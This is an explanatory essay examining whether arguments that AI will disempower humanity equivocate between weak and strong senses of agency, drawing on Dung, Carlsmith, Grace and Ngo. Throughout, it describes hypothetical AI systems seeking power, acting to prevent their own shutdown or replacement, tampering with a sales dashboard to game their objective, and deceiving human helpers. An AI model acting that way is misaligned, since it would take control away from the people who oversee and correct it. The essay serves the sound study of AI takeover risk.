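# Weak and strong senses of agency in arguments that AI will disempower humanity

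## What is the disempowerment argument, and where does agency enter it?

The disempowerment argument is an argument in philosophy and AI safety that advanced artificial intelligence will, or quite possibly will, end human control over the human future. "Disempowerment" means a lasting condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future. Extinction is one form of it. In another, people would survive in a position much like that of chimpanzees today, whose living conditions depend on human plans they cannot influence.

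Much of the debate took place in blog posts and think-tank reports before it reached the philosophy journals. Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith have set the argument out step by step, and both rely on the claim, here called the agency premise, that advanced AI systems will be agents that pursue goals. The premise matters because it separates this worry from the ordinary fear of faulty machinery. A leaking reactor does great harm, but an AI system pursuing a goal might also work against the people who come to repair it.

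### Two versions of the argument

Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, published his version in 2024. It has five premises, which in plain words run as follows:

1. By 2100 humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI by then, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version of it, that is, one that does not try to do what its designers want.
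4. If misaligned AI with this capability exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If AI that has the capability also tries, humanity will lose control of its future by 2100.

Dung concludes that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. He uses "capable" in a strong sense: an AI system is capable of something if it would succeed whenever it tried, just as a chess champion can beat an amateur but may choose to lose. This makes the fifth premise nearly a tautology (only the date could falsify it), so the argument depends mainly on the other four. For the first, Dung points to the gains from training larger models. For the second, he cites commercial and military incentives and the number of states and companies that could eventually build such systems. He supports the third by pointing out that alignment is difficult and that a single failure among many builders is enough.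 The fourth depends on a thesis about the usefulness of power, which gives the argument most of its force. Dung also invites readers to assign their own probability to each premise. The probability that all five are true is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, since humanity might also lose control in some other way.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took six steps and an earlier deadline. By 2070, on his account:

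1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power (research, strategy, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what power over people and their surroundings would make possible.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
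4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with grave effects, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage or more.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith assesses each step assuming that the earlier ones hold. In April 2021 he put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He therefore argues that the risk is disturbingly large, whereas Dung argues that disempowerment will happen. Carlsmith mostly doubted the later steps. He gave the first step, that such systems become feasible, a probability of about 65%. Given his overall estimate of 5%, this implies only about an 8% chance that the other five steps all hold if the first does.

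### Goals, misalignment and instrumental convergence

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives money as an example of an instrumental goal, because people want it for what it buys. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its prices, sales and advertising, and tells it to maximise revenue. The owners want revenue as a means to profits and a business that lasts. If revenue became the system's final goal, the system would pursue it without regard for those purposes. It could sell ten-pound notes for nine pounds each, which would increase revenue until the company went bankrupt.

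This is a case of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers want. Dung calls a system aligned if what it tries to do matches what its designers want from it, and misaligned otherwise. Carlsmith instead applies the term to behaviour, which he calls misaligned when it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. If the system had misjudged the market and driven customers away with a price rise, he would attribute that to a lack of competence. The discounted banknotes are a problem with the objective, because the system is doing very well at the wrong thing.

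Carlsmith describes two ways such a mismatch can arise. First, designers may give the system a proxy, a measure that usually matches what they want but can diverge from it. He lists profits, clicks and likes among the simple examples. In one experiment, an AI system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to steer in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, even if the measure is perfect, training may instil a different goal that happened to coincide with success. A system trained on mazes whose exits all bear a green arrow may learn to look for green arrows. Similarly, the revenue system might come to pursue the figure on the sales dashboard, which it could raise by tampering with the dashboard.

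None of this yet concerns power over humans. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned on the usual definitions, but nobody would need to fear it. To get from misalignment to danger, Dung and Carlsmith both use the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed between 2008 and 2014. The thesis is that a few means, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. Carlsmith's list of these means, taken from Bostrom and Omohundro, also includes better cognitive abilities, better technology and protecting one's present goals from change.

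The revenue system fits the pattern. If the company shuts it down, it earns nothing more. With more computing power it could forecast demand better, and with more money it could buy more advertising. If the owners replaced its goal with a more sensible one, revenue would suffer. The same reasoning applies to a system told to shorten delivery times, and in this sense the means "converge". Power-seeking, which is acting to gain or keep control over resources, options or other agents, is therefore useful for almost any goal. Since people can shut the system down or rewrite its goal, Dung infers that disempowering them would be useful too.

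Carlsmith sees a rudimentary case in an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI systems played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The systems were rewarded only for hiding or finding, yet they learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps because controlling these objects decided who won. He adds that it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the systems.

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's original statement of the thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many goals and in many situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He argues that even Goal Pursuit is not enough for the disempowerment argument, which also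 requires that the agents seek power to a degree that would be catastrophic if they succeeded.

### Where agency comes in

Even if shutting the system down would cut revenue, that doesn't explain why the system would do anything about it. The explanation has to come from what kind of thing the system is, so at this point the argument depends on the system being an agent.

Agency enters Carlsmith's argument in its first step, as a property he calls "agentic planning". A system has this property if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to make plans that would serve them, and carries those plans out. He prefers "planning" to "trying" because people will say loosely that a thermostat is trying to keep a house at a certain temperature, but are less tempted to say that it plans. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, meets his definition, while thermostats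 and forest fires do not. The objectives don't have to be long-term or stay the same across circumstances. A planner also needs what he calls strategic awareness before power can figure in its plans. The Go-playing program AlphaGo lacks it because its model of the world covers only the board.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the step from planning to power-seeking is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead, and warns that it is possible to "conflate weaker vs. stronger concepts at different points in one's reasoning".

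None of Dung's premises is about agency, and he discusses the word only in a note, where he treats agency as a matter of degree. But agency is implied throughout, mostly by the verb "try". An aligned system *tries* to do what its designers want. In the fourth premise, misaligned systems will *try* to disempower humanity. Even a system's capability consists in what would happen if it tried.

Dung's defence of the fourth premise assumes the most about the system's agency. He assumes that the system is a powerful optimiser for its final goals, where optimisation means selecting, from many possibilities, those that score highest on some measure. He argues that such a system will pursue an instrumental goal if it believes that the goal is achievable, that achieving it would be useful, and that the attempt would have comparatively small downsides. (He allows readers who dislike talk of machine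 beliefs to substitute "representations".) The revenue system would have to represent a future in which it had pushed the owners aside, work out that revenue would be higher in that future, and compare this gain with the revenue it would lose by making the attempt.

Some arguments hold that artificial agents will pursue power because power is useful. Thorstad says that many of these arguments assume that the agents have goals and optimise them, often roughly as a utility maximiser would. A utility maximiser is a system that always chooses the option with the highest expected value on one fixed scale of outcomes. Thorstad thinks the assumption may not be obvious, but his own objections do not depend on it.

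Weak agency is behaviour that tends to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances, so that ascribing a goal helps to predict it. A program that resets a company's prices every night has weak agency if revenue rises in booms and slumps and across countries, and an observer can predict its prices rather well by assuming that its goal is to raise revenue. Strong agency is the flexible pursuit of a stable, unified set of goals over long periods and across many domains. An artificial manager would have it if it planned ten years ahead, kept pursuing revenue through every change of ownership, found new means when old ones failed, and accounted for the chance that the board would replace it. In ordinary English, both machines "pursue revenue". The distinction matters because it is clear why the manager might act to prevent its own replacement, but claiming the same of the pricing program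 would require a further argument.

### Equivocation and the two-line form

To equivocate is to use a word in different senses in different premises, so that the conclusion does not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* adds that repeating the same words conceals the break in the reasoning. *On Equivocation* (Stoneham 2003) gives this example: bats are mammals; bats have handles; so some mammals have handles. If "bats" means the animals in the first premise and the sporting equipment in the second, both premises are true, but the argument is invalid because its premises could be true and its conclusion false. If the word means the same thing throughout, the argument is valid, but one of its premises is absurd.

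The equivocations worth arguing about are less obvious. Stoneham adapts a political example: equality between all people is impossible, because individuals differ; socialism presupposes equality; therefore socialism is mistaken. Both premises can sound reasonable, and the wording alone doesn't show whether "equality" has shifted from equal treatment to uniform outcomes, so we have to ask for the speaker's reasons. Stoneham therefore regards equivocation as a flaw in the speaker's evidence more than in her logic. The speaker intends a single meaning, and her argument is valid on that meaning, but she has no good reason for one of the premises. To defend the argument, she would have to support every premise while keeping the meaning fixed.

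Critics have accused arguments about AI of equivocation before. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examined an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They held that "intelligence" in the first premise means a general ability like that of humans, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, while in the second it means only skill at reaching given goals. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between premises, and they argued that using a single meaning makes at least one premise false.

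The word "agent" can raise the same difficulty for the disempowerment argument. The part of the argument in which it occurs comes down to two lines:

1. Advanced AI systems will be agents.
2. Misaligned agents seek power over humans.

It follows that misaligned advanced AI systems will seek power over humans, provided that "agents" means the same in both lines.

| "Agents" in line 1 | "Agents" in line 2 | Does the conclusion follow? | What someone must still show |
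| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| weak | strong | no | that weak agents are, or will become, strong ones |
| strong | strong | yes | that advanced AI systems will be strong agents |
| weak | weak | yes | that misaligned weak agents seek power over humans |

(The remaining combination, strong and then weak, is valid as well, because every strong agent is also a weak one, but it asks for more than the conclusion needs.)

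On the mixed reading in the top row, both premises may be true without supporting the conclusion. Using the word in one sense throughout makes the argument valid, but leaves a premise that still needs support. This is progress, because people can look for evidence about that premise, and the conclusion may turn out to be true.

When the argument is put in terms of probabilities, as Carlsmith does, multiplying the chance that certain systems will exist by the chance that they seek power makes sense only if both figures concern the same systems. If someone bases the first figure on evidence about weak agents and the second on reasoning about strong ones, the product is not the probability that either kind of agent will exist and seek power. Using the same sense of agency for both will usually lower at least one of the figures, by an amount that depends on the reasons for the corresponding premise.

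## What separates weak agency from strong agency?

The pricing program and the artificial manager differ in several respects at once, and a system can resemble the manager in one of them while resembling the program in all the others. Strong agency is therefore easier to discuss as five components:

- Horizon is how far ahead the system looks. The pricing program looks one night ahead, and the manager looks ten years ahead.
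- Scope is how much of the world the goal concerns. A revenue goal can cover one shop, or every market the company could ever enter.
- Unity is having one ordering of outcomes. A manager would have little of it if its purchasing side saved money by running down the stock that its sales side needed.
- Persistence is keeping to the goal over time, through interruptions and changes of circumstance.
- Flexibility is finding new means when the old ones fail. If customers stopped responding to discounts, the manager might launch a second brand, while the program could only go on changing prices.

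An agent's horizon, or how far ahead it plans, is easy to confuse with its persistence, or how long it keeps the same goal. A pricing program can pursue one goal for ten years without ever planning past the next morning. A government may publish a thirty-year energy plan and drop it after the next election. Weak agency requires very little of any component, and because each component comes in degrees, no exact point separates weak agency from strong.

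### When it helps to ascribe a goal

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung sets a low bar for having goals. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states of its body or surroundings in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung holds that a system has a goal when ascribing that goal is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling what the system does, even if nothing deeper is going on inside it.

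Bacteria pass this test because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A chess engine passes too, because an opponent can sometimes make better sense of its moves by assuming that it wants to capture her queen. A table fails because it doesn't do anything. A pocket calculator also fails, because assuming that it wants to get its sums right would not improve anyone's predictions, and it doesn't keep seeking out or restoring any particular state.

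Dung also thinks that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. This seems to conflict with Dung's view of the calculator, because a bare language model doesn't obviously seek out or restore any state either. It returns text when someone sends it text. Perhaps the only difference is that we understand the calculator well enough to predict it without ascribing goals to it.

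Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of computer-science research, discuss Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch. We could coherently describe the switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want current, but the description "does not buy us anything" because we already have a simpler account of the mechanism. Agency then seems to depend on the observer, so an engineer who understood every detail of a chess engine could say it had no goals. Dung rejects that conclusion. He holds that ascribing goals is a way of spotting patterns, but that the patterns exist in the behaviour whether or not anyone spots them. The engineer would still find that the engine tries to capture queens in thousands of different positions.

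Forest fires are a harder case, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A fire brings about one type of outcome fairly robustly, so it satisfies many proposed definitions of agency. It probably fails the predictive test, because you can predict its path from wind, slope and dry wood at least as well as from any goal.

The words "weak" and "strong" also have an older use in this field. Wooldridge and Jennings call a computer system a weak agent if it operates without direct intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative. A stronger agent has all these properties, and its designers also conceive or build it using concepts that we normally apply to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. An email filter that only sorted today's messages could be a strong agent in their sense if programmers wrote it in terms of its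 "beliefs" about the user and its "obligations" towards her. It would still be a weak agent in the sense that matters for the disempowerment argument.

### Habits and calculations

Minimal goal-directedness is the bottom of a scale. For a high level, Dung requires goal-directed control of behaviour, which psychologists contrast with habitual control. A system under habitual control has learned how valuable each *action* tends to be in each situation. A system under goal-directed control represents two things separately: how valuable the possible *outcomes* are, and which actions lead to which outcomes. From these it calculates the expected value of each action *a* over the possible outcomes *o*, and it takes the action with the highest:

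EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Suppose the pricing program must choose between a discount and full prices. A busy shop would be worth £1,000 and a quiet one £400. The shop has a 70% chance of being busy with a discount and a 30% chance with full prices. The discount has an expected value of 0.7 × £1,000 + 0.3 × £400 = £820, compared with £580 for full prices, so the program offers the discount.

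Now suppose half the staff fall ill. The shop would need expensive temporary workers to cope with a crowd, so a busy day would be worth only £300. As soon as a goal-directed program receives the new figure, it calculates that the discount is worth £330 and full prices £370, and drops the discount. A habitual program stores only a value reflecting how well discounts have done on similar days, so it would keep discounting until enough bad days had lowered that value.

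Psychologists use the same idea to test animals. In an outcome devaluation experiment, they train an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward unattractive, and see whether the animal stops. With AI systems, researchers can also examine the algorithm. The two kinds of control correspond to particular forms of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards with or without a model of what its actions lead to.

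A program that knows what its actions lead to is more flexible than a purely habitual one. It can work out the value of an action it has never taken, provided its model covers the case, while a purely habitual program can't form new plans this way.

### Five dimensions of agency

Goal-directedness, with its lower and higher levels, is the first of five dimensions on which Dung compares people, animals and machines. The others are these:

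- Autonomy is the ability to function without anyone's deliberate intervention. Animals start acting on their own, while a television waits for someone to switch it on and ChatGPT waits for a prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. Cats qualify, because they acquire new preferences over their lives.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a go-between. A chatbot that can only produce text has none, since a person must act on what it writes. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have little efficacy although they are agents in every other respect.
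- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another in the service of a goal, or to predict far ahead. It requires the system to have *learned* that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible later. Intelligent animals such as scrub jays have some of this ability.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung's proposal asks for beliefs, together with the capacity to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them.

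Acting for reasons is the most demanding criterion. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that model-based learning systems already do this, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung replies that what Butlin describes is only goal-directed control.

A system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on all the other dimensions. A robot that moved at random might affect its surroundings without any help, but Dung would not call it an agent. Otherwise, the dimensions can vary independently, and many pairs of systems have no overall ranking. One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

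Dung tentatively links four of the five to the danger of power-seeking. Behaviour without a goal will not systematically aim at power, and a system that cannot carry out long plans is unlikely to accumulate much of it. If a system depends on people to start it or to act for it, they can stop helping once they notice what it is doing. He adds that this dependence does not guarantee safety, because the system might deceive its helpers or become more independent. He leaves the effect of intentionality open, because a system that can revise its goals may be harder to predict but also less prone to seek power.

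These dimensions cover only part of strong agency as the disempowerment argument needs it. Planning corresponds closely to horizon, and goal-directed control to flexibility. Autonomy and efficacy describe how far a system depends on people rather than what its goals are like. None of the dimensions corresponds to scope or unity. A gardener whose only ambition is to grow her own vegetables would score high on all five, yet such narrow goals would give her little use for power over other people.

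None of the five dimensions requires consciousness, and neither does weak or strong agency as defined here. Dung allows that some forms of agency might be impossible without it, but he regards this as an empirical question. It also doesn't matter whether a bacterium is "really" an agent. Someone who reserves the word for people can speak of "systems whose behaviour tends towards an outcome" instead, but will still have to explain how we get from such systems to ones that seek power over humans.

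### Goals large enough to make power useful

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo started from strong agency and gave two conditions an agent must meet for the instrumental convergence thesis to be a reason to expect dangerous "influence-seeking", his term for pursuing power either as a means or for its own sake. The agent's final goals must be large enough in scale for things like survival and resources to help with them. It must also identify those instrumental goals and pursue them even when this leads to extreme outcomes.

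Ngo does not think that Dennett's test can tell us whether an AI system meets these conditions. Ascribing goals yields good predictions when we already know which goals a thing is likely to have, as we do with other people. With an enormous neural network, that is the very thing we want to find out. He is no happier with utility theory, which can describe practically any behaviour as maximising something. He therefore looks at how a system thinks, and breaks what he calls goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree:

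1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An advanced model of physics might lack this, if it represented everything except itself.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones. A question-answering system might consider only ways of dividing a question into smaller questions.
3. Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes. Humans do this only in part, since we often keep to a rule whatever the result.
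4. Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects across large distances and long periods.
5. Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best. People lack coherence when an impulse conflicts with a considered aim, or when their goals change a lot over time.
6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change, where a less flexible system would repeat the same pattern of behaviour.

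Ngo's "scale" combines horizon with scope, and his "coherence" combines unity with persistence, but there are good reasons to separate them. For example, a goal can be distant but small, like keeping one house standing for two hundred years, or near but vast, like having every screen in the world show the same advertisement tonight. Power might be useful for both, but the first requires lasting protection of one place and the second requires extensive control very quickly. Planning and consequentialism describe how a system could be flexible. Self-awareness is closer to knowledge than to the structure of a goal, although a system could hardly plan to avoid being switched off without it.

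Ngo also separates an agent's own goals from its design objectives, which are what its makers or evolution selected it to do well. Insects help maintain complex societies without understanding them. Similarly, a program might trade shares so well that it gained great influence over the economy without aiming to or understanding its effect on society. Such a program could be worrying even if it had no reasons of its own for wanting power.

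Even an agent with all six traits might be harmless. Ngo points out that it might never seek influence if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans. Conversely, an AI system that valued power for its own sake could seek influence without many of the traits. His conditions apply to systems that seek power because it is useful for something else, and the disempowerment argument mostly relies on this kind of power-seeking.

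### Systems in between

The agentic planning in Carlsmith's first premise lies between the two ends. His model case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. To count as an agentic planner, an AI system must come close enough to choosing actions for their predicted results that we can forecast its behaviour by assuming it does so. It does not need a particular algorithm or an explicit formula for its objective. It may plan only while it has a task and have no goals between tasks, and it may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself.

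A system that only answers questions can have strong agency, but it must use plans to select its own outputs. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough. Behaviour does not always show whether a system qualifies. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complicated strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith leaves open whether it represents their long-term consequences.

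Strategic awareness, his other condition, requires much more knowledge. The system must be able to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it must use that knowledge in its planning. Carlsmith thinks that various self-driving cars plan but lack this awareness. The condition requires a broad model of the world but not a broad goal. A system might understand the world economy in detail and use that understanding only to finish tonight's stock list. Carlsmith's first premise therefore requires considerable flexibility but leaves the other four components largely open. If power-seeking depends on long horizons or wide goals, the reasons to expect them must come from elsewhere in his argument.

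A different way of describing intermediate systems comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, who grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so that the same degree of control counts for more on a road than in a simulation. Goal complexity rises with the number and difficulty of the subgoals that an agent must balance, up to systems that generate goals of their own without limit. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can perform. Their profiles of four systems, all of them old by now, come out as follows:

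| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo evaluates positions and chooses its moves without human help, but it can affect only a game of Go. The Waymo car drives in real traffic, and it matches or beats the others in every column except generality, because it does nothing but drive. A system's profile can change even when its underlying model stays the same. Tools can raise its efficacy considerably, and memory can raise its goal complexity by letting it carry out a sequence of actions over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that many language models have only episodic memory, which severely limits their pursuit of long-term goals.

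Like Dung, they do not require human-like mental states. They note that a robot can find its way around a room without human-like beliefs about it.

Their scheme is useful to regulators, who need to know what a system can do and how closely to supervise it. It can mislead when applied to the disempowerment argument, because a general system need not have goals of wide scope. A translation system could handle eighty languages and have no goal beyond the page it is translating. Similarly, a system that drops every goal at the end of a journey can still have complex goals during it.

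### Five systems compared

The next table shows how a range of systems score on the five components. The coding agent is an AI system asked to fix a bug in a company's software. It reads, changes and tests the code by itself. The scores are rough judgements about typical cases.

| System | Horizon | Scope | Unity | Persistence | Flexibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | None: it reacts to the present temperature | Low: one room | High: there is only one quantity, so nothing can conflict | High: it keeps its setting until someone turns the dial | None: it can only switch the heating on or off |
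| Chess engine | Low: it looks many moves ahead, but never past the end of the game | Low: one board | High: one evaluation ranks all positions | Medium: the goal lasts for a game | Medium: it can respond to any defence, but only with legal moves |
| Coding agent | Medium: it plans many steps, up to the end of the task | Low: one program and the systems connected to it | Medium: the request, the tests and its earlier training can pull apart | Low: the goal usually lapses with the task | High: it tries another repair when one fails, and can write its own tools |
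| Firm's employee | High: she may plan her career decades ahead | Medium: the firm, her family, perhaps a town or a cause | Medium: she wants the promotion and also her evenings | Medium: she can pursue a project for years, but may change her mind | High: she can learn a new trade |
| Ideal utility maximiser | Open: it depends on which outcomes its scale counts | Open, for the same reason | Complete: one scale ranks every outcome | Complete: the scale never changes | Complete: it takes the best option available, of whatever kind |

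The thermostat has unity and persistence almost automatically, because it controls a single quantity and cannot reconsider. These two components make it no more dangerous, but they would matter far more in the coding agent, which can already find new ways to achieve its goals.

The employee, the most familiar example of an agent in the table, does not have complete unity. Her wishes conflict, and which one she acts on may depend on the day, but she can still save for a house over fifteen years. An agent can do a good deal of long-term planning with an imperfect ordering of outcomes, so we should be cautious about treating unity as all or nothing.

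Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls machines that push towards goals without being utility maximisers "pseudo-agents". The first four rows would all count as pseudo-agents, despite the large differences between them.

Even the ideal maximiser may not be a strong agent. It has unity, persistence and flexibility by definition, but its horizon and scope depend on what it values. If it ranked outcomes only by tonight's revenue, it would set tonight's prices very well but have no reason to seek power that took a year to acquire.

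## How does the charge of equivocation run, and is it fair?

Katja Grace introduced the word "pseudo-agent" in August 2022 as part of an objection to the disempowerment argument. Her AI Impacts post begins with what she calls the basic case, which has three steps:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that goal-directed systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
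3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

"Goal-directed" appears in both of the first two steps, and the reasoning from one to the other works only if the term means the same thing in each, which Grace doubts.

### Which kind of goal-directedness makes goals deadly?

People who accept the basic case give three reasons to expect goal-directed AI. Such systems would be valuable to their owners, and training might produce them even if nobody intended it. Third, according to coherence arguments, a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent and so to become more strongly goal-directed. Grace asks whether these reasons favour the kind of goal-directedness that makes most goals deadly.

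A utility maximiser would be deadly to humans with many of the goals it might have. It has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage over the outcome, which might be every resource in the universe. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could both be happy in a world of red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they would compete for all the energy there is. She allows for exceptions, such as a maximiser that is easily satisfied or cares only about the near future.

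Grace argues that weaker goal-directedness may not be just a less efficient version of the strong kind. A system inclined towards some outcome may not pursue everything that would help to bring it about. It can tend to produce the outcome in many circumstances and still fail to take an excellent opportunity to do so. For example, the pricing program raises revenue in booms and slumps, but if a rival shop came up for sale at a bargain price, the program would go on adjusting prices. To take every worthwhile opportunity, a system must consistently apply one evaluation to everything, and Grace points out that this is part of utility maximisation, "not a law of physical systems".

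Perfect utility maximisation would take more computation than is feasible, so every goal-directed thing that physically exists, humans included, is at best a pseudo-agent. Grace arranges pseudo-agents on a rough spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A slightly better one has a cleverer algorithm for adjusting the heat, and the next also controls the windows. After many more improvements, the system might upgrade the house, pay for research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She adds that a single spectrum may be too simple, since a system's tendency to make itself more coherent may be quite separate from how consistent its present choices are.

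She calls systems "weak pseudo-agents" if they make an outcome much more likely while acting less like utility maximisers than humans do. Her example is a house-tidying machine made of an enormous number of if-then rules. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises its hands to its waist. With enough well-chosen rules, it would tidy the house reliably.

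An observer could predict this machine's behavior fairly well by assuming it wants a tidy house, so it has weak agency. But it never compares different ways of getting the house tidy, so we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ones. If the owner reached for the off switch, the machine would do nothing to prevent it unless somebody had written a rule for that situation. It would also be under no pressure to become a more coherent agent, because none of its rules leads it to examine or improve itself.

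Grace's picture of the future doesn't rely on machines made of reflexes, which may seem a poor model for advanced AI because nobody could write down in advance the steps to a discovery that nobody has made. She describes AI systems that trade shares, direct traffic, or try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They make strategic plans and forecast how the business will develop, but they don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers gave them a different pattern of behaviour. These systems are flexible within a role, like a competent employee, and they are a more serious alternative to the utility maximiser than the house-tidier is.

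Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning at the time produced something closer to the house-tidier, though she added that those systems were not the concern. A coding agent that tries a second repair when the first one fails is already more flexible than her weak pseudo-agents, but it may still have no goal beyond the repair.

### How strong is the push, and how much agency is enough?

Suppose something does push AI systems towards utility maximisation. Grace points out that the push has a finite strength, so it would change a given system at some particular rate. Assuming that a rock has too little goal-directedness to cause disaster and a utility maximiser has enough, there is also some level between them that would lead to disaster. Unless we know something about both the rate and the level, we can't tell whether disaster will follow within a particular time. Similarly, we can't tell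 whether a rising river will flood a town by Friday without knowing how fast the water is rising and how high the embankment is.

This is a particular problem for arguments about disempowerment by a certain date, such as Dung's (by 2100) and Carlsmith's (by 2070). If pressure towards coherence took three centuries to turn ordinary software into a dangerous agent, it would not support either date.

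However, not knowing how much agency is dangerous gives us no reason to think it takes a lot. Grace herself says that humans might not be very far along her spectrum but are already enough like utility maximisers to be alarming. If a human degree of goal-directedness is dangerous when combined with superhuman ability, AI systems may not need to become much more goal-directed than they are now. She presents her objections as gaps that she doesn't know how to fill, and acknowledges that others may have filled some of them.

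### The charge as a dilemma

We can now put the charge as a dilemma for anyone who claims that advanced AI systems will be agents.

If an "agent" is a weak agent, the claim is plausible, because even a chess engine is one. But the usefulness of power does not explain why a weak agent would seek it. The pricing program would raise more revenue if nobody could switch it off, but this does not affect what it does.

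If "agents" means strong agents, it is much clearer why they might seek power, as with the artificial manager that acts to prevent its own replacement. But chess engines and pricing programs are then not evidence for the claim. It needs new evidence that people will build systems with long horizons, wide goals and the other features of strong agency, or that training will produce them.

That evidence may be hard to get. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines goal-directedness roughly as a property of systems that persistently pursue a goal, and regards it as a plausible precondition for power-seeking. But it quotes a researcher who found it "really hard to distinguish between real goal-directedness and learned heuristics", partly because we don't understand the phenomenon well. For example, on an ordinary day the house-tidier would behave just like a machine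 that wanted a tidy house and planned how to get one.

Writers can easily move from the weak sense to the strong one without noticing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable behaviour in which a system consistently steers outcomes towards a target despite obstacles. A chess program has agency on this definition because it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. The text then contrasts agents with the AI tools of the day, which do not maintain objectives from one interaction to the next. But a chess program doesn't maintain its objective from one game to the next either, so by this contrast it seems to be a tool. The text later says that agency enables systems to optimise for their own preservation and may lead them to resist human oversight.

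Each of these uses requires more than the one before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does say that agency isn't risky by itself and that the danger comes from combining it with other capabilities, such as deception and awareness of being tested. But these capabilities don't supply the missing motive. A chess program that understood its situation perfectly might have a reason to keep running until the end of the game, but no reason to run after that.

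The dilemma may overlook a third option, an intermediate sense of agency such as Carlsmith's "agentic planning". *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a forum post, uses his argument as its framework and draws on the philosophy of action for a more exact account of agency. It considers a model built from beliefs, desires and intentions, as well as spectrums of rationality and of representational complexity. An intermediate sense could rescue the argument if it describes a degree of agency that is low enough to expect in advanced AI and high enough to make power-seeking likely. The dilemma therefore doesn't refute the argument, but the argument's defenders have to specify how much agency they mean and use that meaning throughout.

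Another reply to the charge is to accept the weak sense openly. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, hold that many of Grace's objections disappear if we change the argument slightly. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, and they remove the ambiguity by using this behavioural definition throughout. They then need a further premise to connect weak agency to danger, and they look for it in the difficulty of the objectives that people will set.

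### Dung's premises under the dilemma

Grace wrote before Dung published his argument, and nobody seems to have applied her objection to each of his premises in print. The application below is therefore new, and neither of them has endorsed it.

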